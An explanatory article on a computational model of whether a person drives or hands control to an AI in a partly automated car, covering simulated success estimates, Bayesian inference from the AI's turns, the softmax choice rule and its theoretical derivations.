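# Predicting whether a person will drive or let an AI drive, from simulated chances of success and a softmax choice rule

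## The decision to drive or let the AI drive

People in cars that can do part of the driving themselves face a new decision about whether to drive the next stretch or let the car do it. Psychologists, computer scientists and traffic engineers build mathematical models of how people make such decisions, partly to design safer cars. In one model, a person decides by comparing the chance of arriving on time if they drive with the chance if the AI drives. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) present this model in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, using an invented commute.

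Jane and an AI share a car, and both aim to get Jane to work within a time limit. The AI drives first. Partway through the trip, it asks Jane to confirm that it should keep driving. Jane knows about a road closure that the AI has no record of. The AI knows which of three traffic spots is congested, while Jane knows only where the spots are. Neither knows that an accident has blocked a street. Jane refuses and takes the wheel, then reaches the blocked street and runs out of time.

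Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe a case in which the question is reversed. After Jane drives her children to school, the AI offers to drive her to work. She accepts and relaxes. The AI picks a route that seems to have less traffic than her usual one, but a crash is blocking it, and she is late again.

A *handover* is a transfer of control between a human and an AI, in either direction. A *switching decision* is the human's choice, at a given moment, of who drives from then on, even if the choice is to leave control where it is. A *takeover* is a switching decision by which the human takes control from the AI. Jane's switching decision is a takeover in the first story and hands control to the AI in the second. Tsirtsis and colleagues call a switching decision right if the human believed, when making it, that it gave the better chance of success, so Jane's late arrival does not show that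 she decided badly in either story.

Researchers use these terms more loosely. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* uses a separate word, "handback", for the return to automated control. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019), a review of experiments and driver models, uses "take-over" for any transition from the automation to a human driver, including one that a failing system forces on the driver.

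### Kinds of handover

Handovers differ in who starts them and in how much time the driver has. In Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free driving system, a white symbol lights up on the instrument panel when the road is compatible and the driver is paying attention. The driver can then press a button to give the car control, and can take it back by pressing the button again or touching the brake. The driver starts both handovers, but the system can also request one. A red flashing light on the steering wheel means that the driver must take over the steering, perhaps because the system cannot detect the road markings or the driver has looked away. According to GM's *Super Cruise 101* (2025), if the driver cannot take control, the car slows to a stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lights.

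Jane's AI makes a milder request. It will keep driving if she agrees, so she can answer either way, whereas the red light leaves only one proper answer. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, another taxonomy, similarly distinguishes optional from mandatory transfers back to the automation. A model of choice needs the optional kind, because when the driver has to comply, the model could at most predict whether the driver does.

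In a non-emergency handover, as McDonald and colleagues describe it, the car issues a request and the driver resumes control at their own pace. In an emergency, an event such as an unexpected obstacle in the lane sets the pace, and the car may never issue a request because it may not have detected that it needs help. The driver has a "time budget", the interval between the event and the impending crash, in which to look at the road, get hands and feet to the controls, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. Nobody in that position compares their own chances of success with the AI's. US federal investigators are examining crashes in which Teslas ran red lights with the company's driving software engaged, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reports that one of their questions is whether the driver had "prior warning or adequate time" to respond.

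The model therefore suits unhurried requests, which Tsirtsis and colleagues designed it for, but not emergencies. It can also apply to handovers that the human starts, since a driver deciding whether to press the button makes the same comparison as Jane. But it has no account of when a driver starts to consider a handover. In the simulated commutes, the AI always raises the question, at a randomly chosen moment, and Jane only answers.

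Few cars on the road let the driver look away until the car requests a takeover. Driving automation is usually rated on a six-level scale from the engineering society SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human watches the road, ready to take control with little notice. At level 3, the car also monitors the road and requests a takeover when it needs one. As of late 2026, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and GM's Super Cruise both require an attentive driver, as Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports. So does every other vehicle on sale in the United States, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. GM plans a system that lets the driver look away for 2028, while BMW decided in early 2026 to give up level 3, as Mercedes had, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons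 Level 3 automated driving* (2026). In China, the first level 3 models have begun driving in designated areas, as the news site 凤凰网 reports in *L3自动驾驶权责划定 全国大排查启动* (2026).

So most people who use these systems today must supervise them and decide throughout the drive whether to switch, even if the car doesn't ask. Tsirtsis and colleagues ask readers to imagine a future in which Jane can sit back while the AI drives.

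### Beliefs, policies and chances

Jane's decision depends on what she thinks the roads are like. In models of this family, a *belief* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the possible states of the world. Three traffic spots can each be congested or clear, which makes eight combinations, and before the trip Jane gives each one a probability of one in eight. The AI starts from a different belief because it knows the traffic but doesn't know about the closure.

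A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A commuter who cycles on four out of five dry days and takes the bus whenever it rains has a policy, even if she has never put it into words. The model uses one kind of policy to describe which way a driver turns at each point of the route, and another to describe how Jane answers when the AI asks who should drive.

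The *success probability* is the chance of reaching the goal if a given driver takes over now. If a man who leaves home twelve minutes before his train departs catches it on nine mornings in ten, his success probability when he leaves is 0.9. It would be different if he went by bicycle. Jane compares two success probabilities, one for each driver. Both are her own estimates, so they are only as accurate as her belief. The AI might rate its own chances much higher than she does because it expects the closed road to be open.

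A person in a moving car has no time to work out the two numbers exactly, because that would mean considering every combination of traffic conditions along every route that either driver might take. *Bounded rationality* means choosing sensibly within limits of time, knowledge and computation. For example, a shopper might compare four jars of jam out of forty and buy the best of the four. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the human and the AI as "approximate planners", who tend towards the shortest path without always taking it. Although they do not use the term "bounded rationality", they have Jane estimate her chances from a limited number of imagined trips.

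The last idea is *stochastic*, or random, choice, in which the situation determines only how probable each option is, not which one the person picks. A customer who prefers tea will still sometimes order coffee, in the same café at the same hour, for no reason an observer could identify. This randomness is different from uncertainty about the trip. Jane may give herself a 70 percent chance of arriving on time if she drives, but that is separate from the probability that she will choose to drive. She might be nearly certain to take the wheel with only a 30 percent chance of arriving on time, because she thinks the AI has no chance.

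### Why a probability and not a single answer

The softmax rule gives each choice a probability, which lets the model account for people who choose differently in the same situation. Suppose ten people face Jane's situation and seven drive. A model that gives driving a probability of 0.7 assigns their ten choices, in the order they were made, a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. A coin flip assigns them 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. The first model therefore fits the data more than twice as well, though it can't predict which three people will let the AI drive. If the person is the better driver in this situation, a simpler model that predicts everyone will pick the better driver gets seven choices right. But it gives the other three a probability of zero, which makes the probability of all ten choices zero, so it fits the data worse than the coin flip.

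A yes-or-no prediction also ignores how far apart the two drivers' chances of success seem. The simple model predicts with equal confidence that Jane will take over, whether she thinks the AI is slightly worse than she is or hopeless. People presumably waver more when the chances are close. A predicted probability can express this difference, and an experiment can test it.

Car designers have a practical reason to want the rarer answer as well. McDonald and colleagues explain how engineers combine a driver model, recorded driving data and a proposed automation design in a simulation to estimate how many crashes the design would prevent. Such simulations can run huge numbers of takeover scenarios faster than real time and identify the dangerous ones. If one driver in twenty turns down a sensible offer from the car, a simulated driver who always accepts will never produce the trips on which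 that refusal matters. McDonald and colleagues cite one simulation approach that predicted actual crash occurrence to within 3.5 percent, but they also warn that a badly chosen driver model may make the forecast inaccurate. The driver models they discuss mostly concern braking and steering, so a model of who drives would be an addition to them.

To measure how surprising Jane's decision was, Tsirtsis and colleagues use the probability of the switching decision she did not make, which they call its *counterfactual expectancy*. A model that predicted a single decision would give the other a probability of zero.

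### The model in brief

In the model, Jane uses her belief about the roads to imagine the rest of the trip many times, half with herself driving and half with the AI driving. In the AI's trips, it acts on what she thinks it knows, so it may head for the closed road. She then counts how often each driver arrives on time. If she succeeds in 70 of 100 imagined trips and the AI in 40 of 100, she estimates their chances of success at 0.7 and 0.4. Finally, she chooses at random using the softmax rule, which favours the driver with the higher estimate, and does so more strongly as the gap widens. With these invented figures, she will probably drive, but the model leaves some probability that she lets the AI drive.

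Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed these steps and did not set out to test them individually. They needed a predicted switching decision for a study of how people assign responsibility when a human and an AI fail together. The study's 50 participants watched commutes that had already gone wrong and never had to decide who should drive.

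## Simulating both drivers and counting successes

Jane's commute takes place on an eight-by-eight grid of tiles, where white tiles are road and black tiles are not. The car starts in the bottom left corner, and her workplace is in the top right. In each time step, whoever is driving can move the car one tile up, down, left or right. The shortest possible trip takes 14 moves, seven across and seven up. Tsirtsis and colleagues limit the number of time steps for the trip and put obstacles on the road. Each driver has only partial knowledge of the obstacles.

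| Obstacle | Effect | What Jane knows at the start | What the AI knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road closure | Blocks the tile | Where it is | Nothing |
| Traffic spot | Holds the car for 10 time steps if congested | Where it is | Where it is and whether it is congested |
| Accident | Blocks the tile | Nothing | Nothing |

A spot that is congested at the start stays congested for the whole commute. Waiting at one such spot takes more than two thirds as long as the shortest possible trip, so a single wrong guess about the traffic can make Jane late.

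Jane and the AI can both see the three-by-three square of tiles around the car, and they discover an unknown obstacle only when it enters that square. In the first story, Jane can't see the accident until the car is next to it.

The AI asks Jane only once who should drive. Whoever is in control after her answer drives until the car reaches her workplace or time runs out, so control changes at most once. This makes her estimates much simpler, because each imagined trip has the same driver from the request to the end. If she could take the wheel back later, she would also have to imagine whether and when she would switch.

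Formally, the grid is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard framework for several agents who act separately on incomplete information. A *state* is a full description of the world at one time step, including where the car is, who is driving and which obstacles are on the road. The same move in the same state always has the same result, so an imagined trip can turn out differently only because Jane doesn't know the state or because a driver picks a different direction. The two drivers are equally skilled, and the AI moves the car no faster than Jane does. Its only advantage is that it knows the traffic.

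### What each driver believes

At the start, Jane knows which roads are closed, so her belief gives zero probability to every state with different closures. If there are K traffic spots, she gives each of the 2ᴷ combinations of congested and clear the same probability, which is one in eight for three spots.

Both drivers give accidents a probability close to zero. Tsirtsis (2025) explains in a footnote to *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* that the human knows an accident is possible somewhere on the grid but considers it too unlikely to plan for. The probability has to be slightly above zero for the next step to work, because if Jane had ruled out accidents and then saw one, no state in her belief would fit what she saw.

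At every time step, each driver discards the states that contradict the view from the car:

P(s | o) ∝ 1[o = FOV(s)] · P(s)

Here s is a state, o is what the driver sees, and FOV(s) is what the driver would see if s were the true state. The bracket equals one if o matches FOV(s) and zero if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to one. If Jane drives up to one of the three spots and finds it clear, four of her eight combinations are ruled out. She still knows nothing about the other two spots, so the probability of each remaining combination rises from one in eight to one in four.

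### What Jane learns from the AI's turns

While the AI is driving, Jane has a second source of information. A driver whose navigation app leaves the usual road for a side street will suspect a jam ahead, even if the app gives no reason. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *Bayesian inverse planning*. The observer has an idea of how someone with certain goals and knowledge would act, and uses it to work back from the action to the goals or the knowledge. For Jane, the formula is

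P_H(s | the AI heads in direction d) ∝ π_H(d | P̃_AI(s)) · P_H(s)

P_H(s) is the probability Jane gave to state s before the AI's turn. P̃_AI(s) is the belief the AI would have if s were the true state, which includes the traffic in s but not any closures the AI hasn't seen yet. π_H is Jane's route policy. For each combination of traffic, Jane asks how likely she would be to make the same turn if she knew what the AI knows. She then raises the probability of combinations that would make the turn likely and lowers the probability of the others.

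Because P̃_AI(s) leaves out the unseen closures, Jane doesn't take a turn towards the closed road as a sign that it has reopened.

The formula also has Jane assume that the AI drives as she would if she knew what it knows. This is true in the simulated commutes, where both drivers follow the same rule. But a real system might prefer wide roads or avoid difficult junctions, and a passenger who reasoned like Jane would wrongly interpret the resulting turns as signs of congestion.

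Jane learns different amounts from the inference in her two stories. In the first, the AI has been driving and asks her to confirm a right turn, so she can infer something about the traffic from its request before she answers. In the second, she has been driving herself, so she has seen no turns by the AI and must judge its offer from her starting belief and whatever she has passed on the road.

Tsirtsis and colleagues took this part of the model from research on how people work out each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some animations, the dot had to get round a wall, with goals A and B in the two corners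 beyond it. As long as the dot's path was about the shortest way to either goal, people rated A and B as similarly likely. Once it was past the wall and had taken a step towards one of them, they no longer doubted which goal it was heading for.

Of several models, the one that best predicted the ratings used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from all the dot's moves so far, while allowing for the possibility that the dot had switched goals along the way. It did better than simply picking the goal in the direction of the latest move. Allowing for changes of goal gives older moves less weight. Jane's formula gives old and new turns equal weight, which makes sense on a grid where congestion never clears. On a real road, a turn the AI made twenty minutes ago should probably count for less.

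The experiment supports the general idea that people can infer the reasons for a route from the route itself. But its participants could see the whole maze, and the models assumed that the alien could too, so only the alien's goal was unknown. Jane, however, knows the AI's goal and has to infer what it knows. Baker and colleagues sketched how their approach might extend to beliefs but did not build that version.

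Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2023), in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, applied the same reasoning to two characters in a grid. One character, Red, tries to reach a star in ten time steps, and the other, Blue, can push or pull boxes to help or hinder Red. Fifty people watched 24 animations and rated what Blue was trying to do. Their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the intentions the model inferred from Blue's moves. People inferred a motive in both experiments, and were not asked to infer the state of the roads from the way a car was driving.

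### How a simulated driver chooses a direction

Both drivers choose their next move with the same route policy:

π(d) ∝ exp(−τ · ETA(d))

ETA(d) is the time the driver expects the rest of the trip to take if the next move is in direction d. To calculate it, the model treats the grid as a network of tiles and gives each move between neighbouring tiles a duration, averaged over the states in the driver's belief. It then finds the quickest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes. If Jane thinks a spot is as likely to be congested as clear, she plans for a five-step delay, though the real delay will be either ten steps or none. She will see whether the spot is congested when she is one tile away and may still be able to turn off, but her expected travel time doesn't account for this.

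The *route sensitivity* τ determines how strongly a driver prefers the direction that looks quickest. The driver chooses directions at random when τ is zero, and always takes the direction that looks quickest when τ is very large, breaking ties at random.

In an invented example, the direct road at a fork goes through a traffic spot, and a detour avoids it but adds four steps. Jane expects to lose five steps on the direct road, so the detour looks one step shorter to her. Tsirtsis and colleagues set τ to 2, which gives her a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent, of taking the detour. If the detour looked two steps shorter, the probability would be 98 percent.

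The exponential formula defines the policy, but the text that introduces it describes the probability of a direction as "inversely proportional" to its expected travel time. Taken literally, this would give a much weaker preference for the faster direction than the formula does. If the detour took 18 steps and the direct road an expected 19, Jane would choose the detour only 51 percent of the time.

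Even with τ at 2, small chances of a wrong turn add up over a trip. For example, if a trip has 14 moves and each has one wrong direction that would add two steps, a driver who chooses correctly 98.2 percent of the time will get all 14 right on about 78 percent of trips. So if the time limit is tight, some simulated trips fail even on a clear road.

The researchers chose the value of 2 and did not fit it to anyone's driving. Baker and colleagues' model has a similar setting, and 2 was also the value that best matched their participants' ratings. But that value describes how reliably the participants expected an alien to take the shortest path, so it is weak evidence about how reliably they would take it themselves.

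At the same fork, the AI knows whether the spot is congested. If it is clear, the direct road is four steps shorter, and the AI takes it 99.97 percent of the time. If it is congested, the detour is six steps shorter, and the AI almost never goes direct. Jane can therefore tell whether the spot is congested from a single turn by the AI.

Jane learns less from other turns. If the two roads were equally long and only one had a traffic spot, the AI would always avoid the spot when it was congested, but it would also avoid it half the time when it was clear, because it would then have no reason to prefer either road. Seeing the AI avoid the spot would raise Jane's probability of congestion from one half to two thirds.

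### Counting the successes

Jane can now imagine the rest of the trip with either driver, but she can't go through every possibility. A grid without black tiles has 3,432 different 14-move routes, each with eight possible combinations of traffic. In the model, she instead simulates L runs for each option and uses the share that succeed as a *Monte Carlo estimate* of that option's probability of success.

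To estimate her chance if she drives:

1. Start with the car's position, the time left and Jane's current belief.
2. Draw a state at random from her belief. This fixes which spots are congested on this imagined trip, but the simulated Jane doesn't know the result.
3. Let the simulated Jane drive. At each time step, she chooses a direction with the route policy and discards any states that contradict what she sees.
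4. Count a success if she reaches work before time runs out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are L runs, and divide the number of successes by L.

To estimate the chance if the AI drives:

1. Draw L states from Jane's belief.
2. For each state, simulate an AI that knows the traffic in that state but none of the closures it has yet to see. It chooses directions with the same route policy, and it learns about a closure when the closure comes into view.
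3. Count the runs that reach work in time, and divide by L.

Tsirtsis and colleagues mention drawing states only for the AI's runs. For Jane's own runs, they say only that she simulates her driving L times. But simulating a trip requires setting each spot on the route to congested or clear, so step 2 of the first list is the natural way to supply the missing detail.

Both sets of runs start from Jane's belief, but the simulated AI has information that the simulated Jane lacks. At the invented fork, the simulated Jane usually takes the detour, even on trips where the direct road is clear. The simulated AI takes whichever road is quicker on that trip. In the model, this difference gives Jane a reason to accept the AI's offer.

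In the model, she treats the AI's traffic information as perfect. If she imagined the AI with her own belief instead, the two drivers would behave identically, and her estimates of their success would differ only by chance. A driver who suspected that the data were out of date would need to imagine trips on which the AI is wrong about the traffic, but the procedure doesn't include such trips.

The imagined trips also contain practically no accidents, since Jane assigns accidents almost no probability. In the first story, she could not have learned about the blocked street from her simulations, nor about any failure too rare to turn up in L runs.

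### Do people's estimates look like this?

Some evidence suggests that people judge someone's chances in a way that resembles counting simulated successes. In *That was close! A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about decisions*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2022) built a small grid in which a player takes a red or a blue path and wins by reaching a star within ten time steps. Doors on the paths open and close at random. The model finds the shortest way along a path, makes the player stall now and then, and simulates 1,000 trips to get a success rate.

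Fifty people saw 18 such grids and rated, before the player set off, how much they agreed that the player would win on a given path. Their average ratings correlated at 0.83 with the simulated success rates. Wu and colleagues point out that much of this correlation comes from the one grid without doors, where people were confident that the player would win. On the grids with doors, people were unsure and gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and the simulation reproduced this uncertainty.

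Another fifty people watched each trip to the end and then rated whether the player would have won on the other path. These ratings covered a wider range and correlated with the model's at 0.94. But these participants had already seen when the doors opened, so they had much less to imagine. The model's main error was on two grids where the other door opened just in time. People thought the player would probably have made it, while the model simulated more stalling and gave lower success rates.

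Jane's question is closer to the first group's, because she hasn't made her trip yet, and the evidence for that group is thinner. Wu and colleagues also chose the chance that the player stalls in a given step (0.12) and the chance that a door changes (0.19) to make the predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. The participants judged a player on a screen and didn't have to compare that player's chances with their own. The agreement of averages does not show that anyone ran simulations in their head, since people could have reached similar numbers by a rough rule, such as counting the steps to spare.

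### How accurate the count is

A Monte Carlo estimate is partly a matter of luck. Each run succeeds with some true probability p, so the variance of a single run, counted as one or zero, is p(1 − p). The share of successes among L independent runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/L)

The error is largest when p is 0.5. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran 300 simulations in each grid, which gives a standard error of about 0.029 when p is 0.5. About two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error, which is between 0.47 and 0.53 for a driver with a true chance of 0.5. At a true chance of 0.9, the standard error is 0.017. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. With the 1,000 runs that Wu and colleagues used in 2022, the standard error is at most 0.016.

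The paper does not specify whether each driver gets all 300 runs. If the runs were split evenly between the two drivers, each would have 150, and the largest standard error would be 0.041. Either way, the run count is a setting in the researchers' calculation, not an estimate of how many trips a person would imagine, which is probably far fewer.

The standard error measures only the random error from using a limited number of runs. If Jane is wrong about what the AI knows or how it drives, more runs will bring her estimate closer to the wrong value.

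### An example with two routes

The following illustrative example is simple enough to solve without simulation. Two routes, A and B, lead to Jane's workplace. Each has one traffic spot, which is congested with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Either route gets her there on time if its spot is clear, but there is no time to wait in traffic or turn back. If Jane drives, she takes A. If the AI drives, it knows the traffic and takes a clear route if there is one. If both routes are clear or both are congested, it flips a coin.

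The table gives each driver's chance of success for the four possible combinations of traffic, which are equally likely at first.

| Traffic | Jane, taking A | AI, if B is open | AI, if B is closed beyond the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A clear, B congested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A congested, B clear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both congested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

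If both routes are open, the AI is the better choice because it fails only when both spots are congested, whereas Jane fails whenever spot A is congested.

Now suppose that B is closed beyond its traffic spot and that only Jane knows this. Her chance of success is still 0.5, because she was going to take A anyway. The AI now succeeds only if it chooses A and A is clear. It always chooses A when A is clear and B is congested, and it chooses A half the time when both are clear. Its chance of success therefore falls to 0.375, which is lower than Jane's.

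A simulation would probably show this too. With 300 runs for each driver, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.04. The true difference is 0.125, so the estimates would be in the wrong order only about once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose next that the AI is already driving, and Jane sees it head for B. She asks how likely this would be under each combination of traffic. If only A is congested, the AI is certain to head for B, and if only B is congested, it never would. In the other two cases the routes look alike, so the probability is one half. Bayes' rule gives her the following belief:

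- A congested, B clear: 1/2
- Both clear: 1/4
- Both congested: 1/4
- A clear, B congested: 0

Jane's chance on A is now 0.25, because the AI's turn is a sign that A is congested. The AI's chance is zero, because it is heading for a closed road. Both chances are lower than Jane thought, but the difference between them has grown from 0.125 to 0.25, which makes her more likely to take over. By Tsirtsis and colleagues' definition, taking over would be the right decision, even though Jane would still be late three times out of four.

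If B were open, the same turn would have the opposite effect. Jane's chance on A would again fall to 0.25. But the AI would succeed whenever B was clear, and she would now think that 75 percent likely. The AI's lead would grow from 0.25 to 0.5, giving her more reason to let it drive.

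## Turning two estimates into a choice

In the two-route example, Jane gives the AI a 0.75 chance of arriving on time and herself a 0.5 chance. The softmax rule turns the two estimates into a probability for each decision:

π(a) ∝ exp(θ · S(a))

Here a is Jane's decision to drive or to let the AI drive, and S(a) is the success probability she expects from it. The *choice sensitivity* θ sets how strongly a difference in success probability affects her decision. It plays the same role as τ in the drivers' route policy.

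The two probabilities must add to one, so the probability that Jane lets the AI drive is

π(AI) = exp(θ · S_AI) / [exp(θ · S_AI) + exp(θ · S_Jane)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(θ · S_AI) gives a simpler form:

π(AI) = 1 / [1 + exp(−θΔ)], where Δ = S_AI − S_Jane

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape as the AI goes from far behind to far ahead and passes through one half when the two drivers are equally good. As Reverdy and Leonard (2016) explain in *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, θ controls the slope at that point. The slope is θ/4, so if θ is 8 and the drivers are nearly equal, one more percentage point of lead makes Jane about two percentage points more likely to choose the better driver.

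The table gives the probability that Jane chooses the driver she thinks is better. Tsirtsis and colleagues set θ to 8, and the other two values are for comparison.

| Lead of the better driver | θ = 2 | θ = 8 | θ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 | over 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | over 0.9999 |

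In the last row, one driver is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. With θ at 8, Jane still picks the driver certain to fail about once in 3,000 decisions.

In the two-route example, the AI's chance of success is 0.25 higher than Jane's when both routes are open, so she lets it drive 88 percent of the time. Once she knows that B is closed, the AI's chance is 0.375 and hers is 0.5, so she lets it drive only 27 percent of the time. If she then sees the AI head for the closed road, her advantage grows to 0.25 and she takes over 88 percent of the time.

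### What the randomness costs

Jane would do better if she always chose the driver with the higher estimate. With both routes open, she would then have a 0.75 chance of arriving on time. The softmax rule lowers that chance to 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.72. With B closed, the rule lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.47.

The loss is the better driver's lead multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse driver. Jane often chooses the worse driver when the lead is tiny, but she loses little by it, and she almost never does so when the lead is large. If her estimates are accurate and θ is 8, the randomness in her choice lowers her chance of success by at most 3.5 percentage points on any trip, which happens when the lead is about 0.16. Doubling θ would halve this maximum loss.

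### Where the value of θ comes from

Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the value of 8 without fitting it to people's switching decisions. They suggest that later experiments could fit it by asking people how much they expect each action.

Researchers could also estimate θ from the choices themselves. Suppose people face many trips on which one driver leads by 0.25, and they choose the better driver 88 times out of 100. The value of θ that reproduces these odds is ln(88/12)/0.25, or about 8. When the leads vary, the usual method is to find the θ that makes all the observed choices together most probable. Reverdy and Leonard give conditions under which this estimate approaches the true value as the number of choices grows. One condition is that the options differ, because if the two drivers were equally good on every trip, every value of θ would predict a coin flip.

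Another difficulty is that choices depend only on the product of θ and the lead that Jane perceives. Suppose researchers calculate that the AI leads by 0.25, but Jane thinks it leads by only 0.125 and has a θ of 16. She will choose the AI with the same probability as someone who perceives the full lead and has a θ of 8. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) analyses this problem for a similar model, in which the person's beliefs and values must also be estimated. A simulated experiment gave a fairly precise estimate of the sensitivity but left the beliefs and values very uncertain.

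Helzner treats the sensitivity θ as a measure of how closely people's choices follow their own beliefs and values, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A person with a very high θ who is mistaken about a road closure will reliably make the wrong choice between driving and letting the AI drive.

### Exponential or proportional

Tsirtsis and colleagues write that people choose between the options "proportionally to their probability of a successful outcome", but their formula is exponential, as it is for the drivers' turns, and gives different predictions. If Jane chose in proportion to the success probabilities, she would let the AI drive with a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 0.60, compared with 0.88 under softmax. With B closed, the probability would be 0.43 under the proportional rule and 0.27 under softmax.

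The proportional rule responds to the ratio of the two chances, and softmax responds to the difference between them. Three invented pairs show how much this matters:

| AI's chance | Jane's chance | Proportional rule | Softmax, θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

In the last row, both drivers are almost certain to fail. Jane still favours the AI by two to one under the proportional rule, but chooses almost at random under softmax. If her own chance of success were exactly zero, the proportional rule would predict that she always chooses the AI, however small its chance was.

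*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) gives two reasons why economists usually prefer the exponential version. The proportional rule fails when payoffs can be negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions. Neither objection matters much for Jane. Probabilities are never negative, and zero has a definite meaning, so a person might reasonably treat a choice between 0.02 and 0.01 differently from a choice between 0.52 and 0.51.

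A more serious problem is that the plain proportional rule has no setting for how sensitive a person is to differences in payoff. Goeree and colleagues mention a version that raises each payoff to a power before comparing them. With a power of 4.9, this version would match the 88 percent that softmax gives when both routes are open, but it would give the AI about 20 percent when B is closed, where softmax gives 27 percent. An experiment with enough trips at different levels of risk could distinguish the two rules.

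### Luce's choice axiom

Researchers have derived softmax from different starting points, and each derivation gives the randomness in Jane's choice a different meaning. The oldest starts from a condition on choices and assumes nothing about the person's mind. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options should not depend on what else is available. Suppose Jane chooses the AI twice as often as she drives herself when she can also take a taxi. By Luce's axiom, she must still choose the AI twice as often as she drives herself when there is no taxi.

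If every option has some chance of being picked, each can be given a weight equal to the odds of her choosing it over driving herself, with driving herself given a weight of 1. Under the axiom, these odds are the same in every set of options, so the probabilities in any set are proportional to the weights. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in that set gives the probabilities.

The axiom does not determine how the weights depend on the chance of success. Both the proportional rule, which uses the chance itself as the weight, and softmax, which uses exp(θ · S), satisfy it. Deriving softmax also requires assuming that the odds depend only on the difference between the two chances. Each extra percentage point then multiplies the weight by the same factor, whatever the starting level, and only an exponential function does this.

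With just Jane and one AI, there is one pair to compare, so any odds would satisfy the axiom. It can be tested with drivers of several abilities. If softmax with θ at 8 is right, people choose a driver with a 0.75 chance of success over one with a 0.5 chance at odds of about 7.4 to 1, and choose 0.5 over 0.25 at the same odds. The axiom then requires the odds for 0.75 over 0.25 to be the product, about 55 to 1.

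Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) defend this description in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. They prove that people who satisfy the axiom act as if they first narrow the options to those that are best by some consistent preference, then break the tie at random in a regular way. But this gives little support to calling Jane rational. Softmax gives both drivers a positive probability, so both would count as best, and their chances of success would affect only how she breaks the tie.

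*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) extends the approach to people who deliberate for different lengths of time. If their choices satisfy Luce's axiom for every deliberation time, and the relative strength of their preferences stays consistent as they deliberate, their choices follow a softmax rule whose noise level depends on how long they deliberate. Jane's θ could then differ between a hurried answer and a considered one.

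### Noise in the comparison

Another derivation assumes that Jane always picks the driver who seems better at the moment of choice, but that something random shifts how good each driver seems. She compares S_AI + ε_AI/θ with S_Jane + ε_Jane/θ, where the two ε terms are independent random disturbances. A larger θ makes the disturbances smaller. Jane chooses the AI if

ε_Jane − ε_AI < θΔ

The result depends on how the disturbances vary. If each has a *Gumbel distribution*, the probability that it is below x is exp(−e^−x). The probability that the difference is below x can then be found by averaging over all values t of ε_AI:

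∫ exp(−e^−(t + x)) · e^−t · exp(−e^−t) dt

Substituting z = e^−t turns this into the integral of exp(−z(1 + e^−x)) over z from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^−x). Replacing x with θΔ gives the softmax rule.

The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) credits this result to the psychologist Anthony Marley. The economist Daniel McFadden completed it in 1974 by showing the converse, that the softmax formula implies Gumbel disturbances. But Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other distributions can produce the same logistic curve when there are only two options. The Gumbel distribution is the only possibility once people also choose among three options.

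The exact distribution of the disturbances hardly matters for Jane's decision. If they followed a bell curve scaled to give the same 88 percent at a lead of 0.25, she would choose the better driver 68 percent of the time at a lead of 0.1 and 99 percent at 0.5. Softmax gives 69 and 98 percent. Detecting differences this small would take thousands of switching decisions.

The size of the disturbances matters more. On this account, the difference between the two disturbances shifts Jane's comparison on each trip. With θ at 8, that difference has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, almost as large as the AI's lead when both routes are open.

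That something could be a mistake, such as a lapse of attention or a misjudged distance. It could also be a good reason that the researcher doesn't know about. Jane may want to make a phone call, or may enjoy driving on some mornings. *Logit* defines the disturbance as the part of a person's utility that the researcher treats as random. Under this definition, Jane may be perfectly rational, and θ describes how much the researcher doesn't know about her. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often interpret the noise this way than as a limit on people's reasoning.

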